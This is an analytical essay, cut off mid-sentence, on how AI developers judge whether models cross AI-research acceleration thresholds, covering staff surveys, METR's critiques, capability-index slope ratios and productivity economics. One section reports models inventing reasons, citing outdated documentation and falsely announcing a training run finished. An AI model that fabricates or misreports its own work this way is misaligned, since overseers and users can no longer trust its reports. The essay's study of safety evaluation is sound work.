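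METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review. It also wrote an updated version without this criticism, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Anthropic counted a respondent who had not said no as part of a unanimous no because it judged that the person had misunderstood. That judgment may well have been right, and one missing answer makes little difference to the statistics. But a survey meant to show what staff think should not include an answer supplied by the company whose model is under review.

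### METR's objections to the method

Anthropic had called the survey one of its main inputs for the decision. METR criticised several features of the survey and considered two of them significant.

One limitation of the survey was that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same result as 16 who each saw a 0.1% chance. Anthropic needed to know whether the threshold was very unlikely to be crossed, but could not learn this from the survey.

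METR's other significant objection was that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their own work. METR especially doubted that people who hadn't used a model for long could judge how much better it might perform with more elicitation.

METR considered the remaining problems minor:

- **Framing:** The survey's title and opening line told participants that it would help to decide whether the next tier of safeguards applied. The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have encouraged people to understate what the model could do.
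- **Follow-up:** Anthropic only questioned people whose answers implied more risk, and some may have felt pressure to change their answers in a conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the exchanges.
- **Sample:** Sixteen responses are weak evidence.

METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, while Anthropic's report left that word out. A respondent could reasonably think that a determined three-month effort would be enough but modest improvements would not. That respondent would have answered "unlikely", and readers of the report would have assumed the answer applied to the determined effort too.

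One-sided follow-up can bias a result even when nobody feels any pressure. If Anthropic checks only the five answers that suggest the model might qualify, the count can fall to zero but cannot rise above five. If two of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question, and imagined replacing a senior researcher rather than an entry-level one, no one would have found out. The inconsistent answers were a good reason to contact some of the five, but Anthropic could have looked for inconsistencies among all 16.

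Anthropic later described a similar problem in how it checked staff claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. On inspection, the contributions were smaller or different than people had first thought. Anthropic acknowledged that looking mainly at positive claims introduced some selection bias.

METR recommended several repairs:

- add an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage
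- survey more people
- describe what access they had to the model and for how long
- use neutral wording

These changes are easy to make, and the first would have fixed the most serious problem. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based this conclusion on evidence from outside the survey.

### The developer trial behind METR's doubts

METR's scepticism about self-reports came partly from a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

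The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved enormously since. METR later tried to repeat the trial, and the results leaned towards a speed-up. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back some of their tasks, so METR did not consider the new estimate reliable. METR still uses self-reports. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes a METR survey, conducted between February and April 2026, of how 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers use AI tools at work.

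The original trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all. The developers in it overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their productivity estimates would make a model look closer to the threshold than it was, so the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's surveys made the models look too weak.

But the question about replacing a researcher requires people to imagine better software than exists today, and they may not think of the improvements that would matter most. Someone could therefore overestimate how much time a model saves today and underestimate what it could do in three months. Anthropic's heavy users also had far more practice with AI than many of the developers in the trial. That probably makes them better judges, although some may be biased in favour of their own company's product.

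### Why a majority is the wrong test

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the rule in the Opus 4.5 survey. It would have allowed Anthropic to conclude that the model was below the threshold even if eight of the 18 participants had said it could automate a junior researcher's job. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of the staff said yes, there would be a substantial chance they were right. He agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold, but he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card.

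The rule is very permissive. If a quarter of all staff would say yes, a random sample of 18 has fewer than nine yeses about 98% of the time. Even if 40% would say yes, the sample has fewer than nine about 74% of the time.

There are good reasons to take a minority who say yes seriously. They may have watched the model do the job, while many of those who say no may never have tried it. One engineer with an unusually good scaffold could know more about the model's limits than the other 17 participants combined. On Anthropic's kernel task, a better scaffold more than doubled the result for Opus 4.6.

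On the other hand, a quarter of the staff might say yes because a quarter of them do work that is easy to automate. The Opus 4.6 survey asked people about their own domain, so they could all be right even if the model could not do most entry-level research jobs. A yes from a minority is a strong reason to investigate, but not to declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic's later expectation of many yeses across most or all domains addresses this problem better than a simple majority does, but it is still too permissive as a test for ruling the threshold out.

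### What zero of 16 shows

Suppose that everyone at Anthropic had answered the question, and that a share p of them would have said yes. The chance that a random sample of 16 contains no yeses is (1 − p)¹⁶. The largest share that is still compatible with that result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So even if every one of the 16 answers was a considered no, up to about 17% of the staff, or one in six, could have disagreed. If the missing answer is left out, zero of 15 gives a limit of about 18%. Larger samples give much tighter limits:

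| People asked, with no yes answers | Largest compatible share of yeses |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures assume random sampling and correct answers. Anthropic picked the Opus 4.5 participants mostly from its heaviest users, so their answers do not represent the whole staff. It searched more widely for Opus 4.6 participants but still did not choose them at random.

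The follow-up affected the result more than the sample size did. Before it, five of the 16 people (31%) said that a replacement was likely or already possible, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 59% for the whole staff. Most of that range lies above the 17% upper limit that applies after the follow-up. Interpreting the survey therefore depends mainly on whether to believe the first answers or the revised ones, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the exchanges.

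### Why the share of yeses is not a probability

Staff survey answers are evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Their strength depends on how often staff would say yes if it had, and how often they would say yes if it hadn't. If a quarter of the staff say yes, it therefore doesn't follow that there is a 25% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

Suppose that before running a survey, Anthropic thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and then four of 16 people say yes. In the first column below, staff usually notice when a model can do the job but also raise quite a few false alarms. In the second, they are slow to notice but rarely raise a false alarm. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem and treats the 16 answers as independent.

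| | Staff quick to say yes | Staff slow to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes if the threshold is crossed | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a yes if it is not crossed | 10% | 5% |
| Probability of crossing after 4 of 16 yeses | 3% | 93% |
| Probability of crossing after 0 of 16 yeses | Below 0.01% | 0.3% |

Depending on how easily the staff are convinced, the same four yeses make it almost certain that the model has crossed the threshold or almost certain that it hasn't. Greenblatt's conclusion fits the second column, where a model above the threshold would convince about a quarter of the staff. In the first column, such a model would have convinced many more. Anthropic can't directly tell which column is closer to the truth, because its staff had never worked with a model that everyone agreed could replace an entry-level researcher.

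Zero yeses look reassuring in both columns only because the calculation treats the answers as independent. But colleagues use the same tools, hear the same stories about the model's failures and discuss them with one another. If 16 answers provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the probability in the second column is about 15% instead of 0.3%. Asking more people from the same teams wouldn't help much.

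The options in the survey add another difficulty, because respondents were asked whether a replacement was more likely than not, rather than whether the model had crossed the threshold. If all 16 thought there was a 40% chance of a replacement, none of them would say yes.

### What replaced the surveys

By April 2026, everyday use of the model had replaced the survey as Anthropic's main evidence. Anthropic describes its decision about Mythos Preview as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying its policy. The officer talked to employees and observed research workflows. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgment is hard to show to others.

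In some ways that is a better method. A conversation can reveal what a person means by "replacement", and someone who sees many teams can notice differences between them. But it still relies on staff opinions, and it has no known sample, fixed questions or count of those who disagreed. METR could find a miscounted answer in the Opus 4.6 survey because the survey had recorded individual answers.

Anthropic skipped the survey for Claude Sonnet 5 in June. According to Webull, Anthropic then said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, and that it was now less confident of this. Anthropic was now asking how fast the whole company was working rather than whether a model could do a colleague's job.

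### A better survey

A developer that still wants to survey its staff could run a much better survey with little staff time. If 60 people spent two hours each, the survey would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. If the 60 were chosen at random and none answered yes, then probably no more than about 5% of all staff would answer yes. The developer should draw the names at random within each research area, and every participant should already have used the model for at least two weeks with the best scaffold available. It should also report the heaviest users' answers separately, since they may have seen abilities that others missed.

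The survey should describe the job concretely, perhaps by listing what recent entry-level hires on the participant's team did in their first six months. Participants would then give a percentage chance that the model can do that job now, and another that it could after three months of serious work on scaffolding. They should answer before discussing the model with colleagues. Someone outside the team that built the model should collect the answers and follow up with a random selection of participants, regardless of their answers. The developer should publish both the first and the revised answers.

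The developer could check how far to trust the percentages by also asking for predictions it can test. Each participant might choose five tasks that a junior colleague finished recently and estimate the chance that the model would complete each one alone. The developer would then run the model on these tasks. If it completed half of the tasks that participants had given a 20% chance, the developer would have little reason to trust their low estimates for the whole job. The test would show whether participants tend to underestimate the model, but not whether they can judge months of work.

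Finally, the developer should decide in advance how to respond to a yes. A sensible rule would be to run a practical trial whenever a participant gives more than a 50% chance, with the model taking over the entry-level work of that participant's team for a few weeks. Even a failed trial would be more useful evidence than a revised opinion. If the model succeeds, the developer can repeat the trial in other teams.

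A staff survey would work reasonably well for thresholds about replacing staff, including Anthropic's current one if the survey also covered senior roles. It is less suitable for a threshold about the pace of progress. A researcher can say whether a model could do a junior colleague's work, but can't tell from their own work whether the company's models are improving twice as fast as before, or why.

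## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

A model that is nowhere near replacing a researcher can still greatly speed up a company's research. Anthropic's current threshold covers that case with its doubling condition, but no test of a single model can show whether a company meets that condition. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development either, as Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

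With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic began to track how fast its models were improving. It wanted to detect AI-attributable acceleration, the part of any speedup that comes from AI doing the research. More staff or chips would also speed up progress, but they would not start the feedback loop that worries Anthropic, in which AI accelerates its own development.

The overall pace is still a sensible place to start. Anthropic reasons that if models are improving no faster than before, AI is very probably not driving an acceleration. If they are improving faster, someone has to find out why. But this test could miss a large contribution from AI if something else, such as a late delivery of chips, slows progress at the same time. Under Anthropic's July wording, AI that only makes up for a slowdown does not cross the threshold, though the pace could then jump as soon as the chips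 arrived.

### How hundreds of benchmarks become one number

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to track the pace, so Anthropic uses a capability index that links many benchmarks of different difficulty. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The basic formula is:

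expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the collected scores.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and one with 155 scores 73%. A model at 170 scores 98%, and one at 175 scores 99%. The same five points of capability add 23 percentage points in the middle of the scale but about one near the top, so a small error in a score near the top becomes a large error in the estimated capability.

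The index can compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide error bar. Anthropic calculates these error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much a score depends on which benchmarks from the collection are used, but not what score a different collection would give. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

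### How the breakpoint changes the slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots scores over time for only those of its models that advanced the frontier. It picks one model as the breakpoint and fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier slope, so a ratio of 1 means the pace was steady and 2 means it doubled.

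The choice of breakpoint matters a lot when there are only a few models. Suppose a company has released six:

| Model | Months since the first release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 130 |
| B | 6 | 137 |
| C | 12 | 144 |
| D | 18 | 151 |
| E | 21 | 154.5 |
| F | 24 | 163 |

Scores rise by exactly 14 points a year across the first five models, and model F is 5 points above the line through those scores. The next table gives the ratio for three breakpoints, with an ordinary least-squares line fitted on each side and the breakpoint model included in both fits.

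| Breakpoint | Early slope (points a year) | Late slope (points a year) | Ratio | Ratio if F had scored 161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 14 | 18 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| D | 14 | 24 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| E | 14 | 34 | 2.43 | 1.86 |

Moving the breakpoint changes only the late slope. With an early breakpoint, that slope averages F's jump with months of ordinary progress, while with a breakpoint at E it reflects just the jump. The ratio also depends on release dates. If F had come out three months later with the same score, the ratio with the breakpoint at E would have been 1.21.

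One more model would be far more informative than any choice of breakpoint. If model G appeared in month 30 with a score of 170, the company would have gone back to its old pace after a single jump, and the ratio from E would fall to 1.41. If G instead scored 180, the faster pace would have continued, and the ratio would stay at 2.43.

Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios of late slope to early slope from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. At Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but that late slope covers only the two months between two releases. The early slopes are almost the same, as in the invented example.

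The ratios ranged from slightly below 2 to more than twice that, so Anthropic could not use the index to rule out the acceleration it was looking for. Anthropic reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. But its conclusion says that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The bend is probably real in Anthropic's data, but its size is too uncertain to put much weight on any particular estimate.

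### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward but still decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that these people had not had significant help from the AI models of the time, which were weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish what the advances were, and it concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public.

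Interviews are a good way to find out who had an idea, but a worse way to find out how much time AI saved. Suppose a researcher must test 20 ideas to find one that works. If AI writes the code for the experiments and cuts the search from six months to four, the researcher can truthfully say that a person made the discovery, although AI made the search 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic may have asked about this kind of help, but it used the word "significant" instead of giving a number. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could trace to particular advances, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the jump those advances explain.

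Anthropic also argues that the slope is backward-looking. The research behind Mythos Preview relied on earlier models, so even if AI had caused the bend, that would be little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. Redwood Research treats this as a fairly minor issue, but the objection seems right. Anthropic's argument shows at most that earlier models caused the speedup, and the doubling condition concerns the company's pace, whichever model is responsible.

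Anthropic's evidence from everyday use is better on this point. When Anthropic checked supposed major contributions by Mythos Preview, it found that in some of them the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, which is useful to a research team but is not independent discovery.

Data on research inputs would help to separate the causes. METR had asked Anthropic to report measures such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on each input to AI research, which could give earlier warning than staff surveys. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later paper by economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), similarly asks companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The paper found no data on how much computing power companies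 use to run models for research.

The inputs with available data are growing very fast. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Such steady growth fits a straight trend line, so it doesn't explain a bend by itself. But if a company suddenly used much more computing power for one model, the company's trend would bend even if AI had done none of the research.

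R&D World reports that Mythos Preview launched at five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models, which suggests that it is a larger and more expensive model. A one-time jump in model size can happen without changing the pace of progress afterwards.

### What later models did to the trend

The next release, Opus 4.7, fitted that explanation. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was about one point above the old trend line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year, the slope Anthropic used for this comparison. Opus 4.8 was also on the trend.

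But neither model rules out a speedup in research. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before it had made much use of Mythos Preview, and both Opus models were below the frontier, so the slope ratio includes neither.

| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | – | On it |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | On it |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | – | Above it |
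| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | Above it |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Above it |

R&D World reports the first three scores from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.8 score from 11 benchmarks, compared with 67 for Mythos 5 and 40 for Opus 5. It also refits the whole index each time, so scores from different releases don't match exactly.

If the scores were comparable, they would support two different interpretations. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came out about two months apart and differ by 3 points, a pace of roughly 18 points a year. That is only slightly faster than the old pace, which suggests a single jump followed by ordinary progress. But Opus 5 came out a little over three months after Opus 4.7 and scores 8 points higher, a pace of close to 30 points a year, about twice the old one. This could be real acceleration, or Anthropic could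 have applied what it learned from Mythos to its Opus models. The error bars are about 4 points either way, so neither interpretation is secure.

Anthropic does not see Opus 5 as a further change in slope, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio because the model's score, though nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Leaving it out did not help Anthropic's case, since Opus 5 gained less than a point in about six weeks and including it would probably have made the late slope flatter.

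Anthropic also looked at its internal measures of how much AI was helping, which showed no jump when Opus 5 arrived. Most of the acceleration was in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment. Anthropic concluded that the total acceleration was short of a sustained doubling, but it publishes few of these measures for competitive reasons. In September it released Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as an advance on the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. A new frontier model tests the trend better than another Opus model just below the frontier.

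### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Anthropic also estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported for Mythos Preview in an informal poll makes overall progress less than twice as fast. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40×.

The simplest way to see why progress lags behind productivity is a model in which the rate of progress goes with the square root of research labour:

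rate of progress = constant × labour^0.5

With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.41 (2^0.5) times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour. With any other exponent a, doubling the pace takes 2^(1/a) times the labour.

The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration. It assumes that computing power for experiments stays the same, so extra researchers share the same chips. It also assumes that AI adds the same mix of skills that the staff already have. If AI mainly writes code, people have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become Anthropic's bottleneck. The last assumption is that the exponent stays the same however much labour a company adds, which is doubtful for 10-fold or 40-fold increases.

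Redwood Research uses a slightly more detailed model. It assumes that the speed of algorithmic research scales with labour to the power of about 0.55, and that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. With four times the labour, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast, so overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes about 5.3 times the labour.

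That is very far from Anthropic's 40×, and the exponent accounts for the difference. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Keeping the rest of its model the same gives:

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress with 4× labour | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28× | 39× |
| 0.3 | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.5 | 1.67× | 6.3× |
| 0.55 | 1.76× | 5.3× |
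| 0.7 | 2.09× | 3.7× |

Anthropic's figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just below Redwood Research's range. At the top of that range, a true fourfold gain would already have met the doubling condition. Anthropic hasn't published the estimate behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has good evidence for a low exponent or used a different kind of model.

The reported gain may also be the wrong input. The formula requires an estimate of how much faster everyone would have to work without AI, in meetings and planning as well as coding, to match the help they get from it. The staff may instead have estimated how much longer their present tasks would take without AI. That number is usually larger, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth the effort. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI's help was equivalent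 to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast, which gives only 1.18 times the progress. Redwood therefore reaches a conclusion close to Anthropic's, but disagrees about how safe the margin would be if the fourfold gain were real.

### What economists say about the exponent

Cunningham and colleagues would rather measure AI's total effect on research directly than choose a formula in advance, and they don't assume a constant exponent. They doubt that anyone knows how people, AI models and computing power combine to produce better algorithms, because this depends on how humans and AI differ and on how much research benefits from extra intelligence. An earlier attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power for experiments was inconclusive.

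They also separate the immediate effect of extra labour from a slower one. Ideas may become harder to find as a field advances, so a given amount of research brings smaller gains over time. A common way to write both effects, from the economist Charles Jones, is:

new improvements = labour^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, λ is the exponent on labour, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Doubling the labour makes efficiency grow 1.41 times as fast at first, but each doubling of efficiency then lowers its growth rate by about 7%. After efficiency has doubled five times, its growth rate is back where it started unless labour has increased again. A company could therefore see a real acceleration from AI that fades by itself.

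Whether the acceleration fades depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but is rising. Over 15 points, a 9% gain per point compounds to make research 3.6 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it eight times as productive. They call the calculation tentative, and it relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

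A 9% return is evidence against runaway growth, but it does not show that Anthropic is below its threshold. The pace of AI research could still double and then level off. Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger before any feedback loop becomes extreme, so a temporary doubling caused by AI might count as crossing it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of research than at others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much computing power as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would only become twice as efficient, and further gains would have to come from the other process. An index like the AECI could rise steeply for a few months and then return to its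 old slope.

Algorithmic efficiency would be a more direct measure of research progress than benchmark scores, but estimates of it vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves 3.5-fold a year, and another of tenfold. If the pace doubled from 3.5-fold a year, two years of progress would fit into one and efficiency would improve about 12-fold a year, which is close to the second estimate. A company that switched measurement methods could therefore easily mistake the difference between methods for an acceleration.

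### Other measures of research pace

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at that level or higher, and none was at AL5.

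Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Models can overrate their own family, which would make the share too high, but a consistent bias would not explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The ratings could also have risen because staff changed how they wrote about their use of AI.

The main difficulty is converting the share of work AI does into a rate of research progress. Suppose Claude leads on 26% of the work, collaborates on 64%, and plays little part in the remaining 10%. If people need a tenth of the time they used to for the first group and half for the second, the staff work about 2.2 times as fast overall. If they need a quarter and four-fifths, they work only about 1.5 times as fast. In Redwood Research's model, those speed-ups make progress 1.37 and 1.16 times as fast. The same 26% is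 therefore compatible with quite different rates of progress, neither of them close to double the original rate in this example.

The index could be more useful for the condition about replacing staff. If nearly all the work reached AL5 at an acceptable cost, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic still needed its researchers. A rise in AI's share of the work would also provide a warning before that point. But that share can rise even when the important work hasn't changed, if cheap AI labour leads a company to add thousands of minor experiments to the total.

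OpenAI measures how well its models do research tasks, including code changes that its own staff made. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI also posted an update in early September on its efforts to automate research. Results on research tasks are available as soon as a model is ready, and they could support a finding that the model is as helpful as a mid-career engineer. They can't show that OpenAI's lagging indicator, a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time, has been met, because a company might automate every three-day task it has and still wait months for the results of a large training run.

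Google DeepMind can judge its acceleration level from data on its own progress. In principle, this measure fits a threshold's wording more closely than any other, but it also comes later than any other because it can only detect a speed-up that has already happened. Google DeepMind would still have to show that AI caused the speed-up. For Gemini 3 Pro, it relied on low RE-Bench scores instead.

| Measure | What it could show | How late |
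|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope ratio | A doubled pace, but not its cause | Months after the pace changes |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | That AI can replace staff, if nearly all work reaches AL5 | Possibly early |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Help equal to an engineer's, or a very capable research agent | When a model is ready to test |
| Google DeepMind's progress data | That its acceleration level is met, if AI is the cause | After the speed-up |

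How quickly Anthropic's index could show a speedup depends on its error bars. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 4 points on either side. If a pace of 14 points a year doubled, it would take about three and a half months for a new model to score 4 points above the old trend line. Even then, Anthropic would need another frontier model or two to tell a lasting change from a single jump. The research behind those models would have taken place some time before their release.

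### Acceleration with people still in charge

In its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR argued that ruling out full automation is not enough. AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only set the direction. Progress could then speed up massively, with the same risks as full automation, even though the company would still need its researchers. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview.

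In that assessment, Anthropic considered such an acceleration possible but "unlikely by default" unless AI could replace many senior researchers or had an extreme strength that its staff would notice.

The disagreement depends largely on the exponent on labour. If people spend 19% of their research time on setting direction and AI does the rest almost instantly, their work goes about 5.3 times as fast. In Redwood Research's model, that is enough to double the pace of progress, with people still making every important decision. If doubling the pace requires their work to go 40 times as fast, as Anthropic estimates, people could do only 2.5% of it. A model that did the other 97.5% would be close to replacing the research staff, so on Anthropic's numbers the pace would be unlikely to double without near-complete substitution.

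The time people need to direct the work matters just as much. If direction takes 40% of a project, the speed-up is limited to 2.5×, and progress in Redwood Research's model is only about 1.4 times as fast. That would support Anthropic's side of the argument even with an exponent of 0.55. A company could estimate this share and the exponent by recording how researchers spend their time before and after a new model arrives, and by giving some teams more AI help or more computing power than others.

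Anthropic expects that staff would notice an extreme strength, but this is less convincing when the gains are small and numerous. If AI halved the time for each of 50 routine steps, no single contribution would look like a breakthrough, and the people involved might misjudge the total. METR's scenario is therefore a strong reason to measure the pace of research separately from whether AI can substitute for researchers, as Anthropic began to do in April.

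## Who makes the determination and how doubt is handled

Test scores, staff surveys and measures of research pace all left some doubt about whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed Anthropic's AI research threshold, but Anthropic still had to decide. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same kind of decision about their own models.

### The last step at each company

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes what the company calls the "ultimate determination", after subject-matter experts write up what they have learned about a model and colleagues comment. The experts draw on automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, and outside assessments. They also look at how the model's abilities changed during training and what the versions ready for release can do.

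At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this process for the judgment that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The group and the leadership both had an internal report with details that OpenAI withholds from the public, such as information that could help attackers.

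Google's framework gives the decision to internal governance bodies. For weapons-related levels, Google DeepMind describes a "holistic, expert-led decision" based on question sets, simulated misuse by experts and outside testing. For AI research, it set the critical capability levels where its researchers saw a meaningful need for stronger safeguards. It doesn't try to calculate how much a model adds to the risk of harm in this area, because the scenarios are abstract and there is no historical data.

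None of the three companies has published a rule for weighing one kind of evidence against another. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" and Google's "subjective analysis" leave the weighing to whoever makes the decision. When people disagree about a finding, outsiders can't tell whether the dispute is about the facts or about how much each fact should count. No rule could remove judgment entirely, but a company could say in advance whether test scores or staff impressions take priority when they conflict.

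In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI concedes that interpreting even the industry-wide limits it has proposed "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published its finding six weeks later, on 7 April. Its main evidence came from that internal use, so if the model had been able to accelerate research dramatically, it could have been doing so before Anthropic found out. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before the wider internal release, but the review was about whether the model might damage internal systems, not how much research it could do.

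### Failure examples in place of scores

The Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic finds the basis for this judgment hard to show because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test. Anthropic therefore published three examples of the model failing at real work.

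In one case, a user was simplifying some of Anthropic's software and wondered whether a line of code was necessary. The line inserted a placeholder reply whenever two user messages would otherwise appear in a row. Mythos Preview agreed that the line was unnecessary but invented a reason for its existence. It then reversed itself and claimed, citing outdated documentation from memory, that Anthropic's interface rejects consecutive user messages. When the user asked it to test this, it sent two user messages in a row and got no error. Its first answer had been right apart from the invented reason, and it could have run the test at the start.

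The second example is the tutorial with four factual errors. Mythos Preview was supposed to explain how to adapt techniques for one kind of chip to another. It had read the relevant code but had not checked what Anthropic's production models use, so the tutorial's main argument was irrelevant to them. Later in the session, it mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and announced that the run had finished. A researcher might have noticed that the model in training was still making too many errors for a finished run, but Mythos Preview noticed this only after the user questioned the claim.

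For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic published five more examples. It labelled two as fabrication, three as ignoring a correction, two as skipping an easy check and one as failing to follow instructions, with some given more than one label. These are much the same faults as in April, which supports Anthropic's claim that they are typical of its models. The examples mattered less to the outcome this time because Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in ability, and it had already found that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. If the officer was wrong in April, the May finding is probably unreliable too.

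These cases are more informative than a bare statement that the model lacks judgment, and a reader with research experience can form an opinion about them. Their main weakness is that Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems for cases that were representative and easy to share. Such a search will turn up failures for any model, however good. Readers can't tell from the examples whether the model fails in one project in three or one in three hundred, or how often people fail at the same work.

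### Whether an unreliable model can still speed up research

The failures are reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's research staff. A company can't hand a long project to a model if it regularly reports unfinished work as finished and doesn't run a ten-second test. The failures are much weaker evidence about acceleration, because people can check the model's work and keep only what is good.

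Suppose a task takes a researcher 10 hours. A model attempts it first, at negligible cost, and the researcher checks the result. If the model has failed, the researcher does the whole task from scratch. The gain depends on how long the check takes as well as on how often the model fails:

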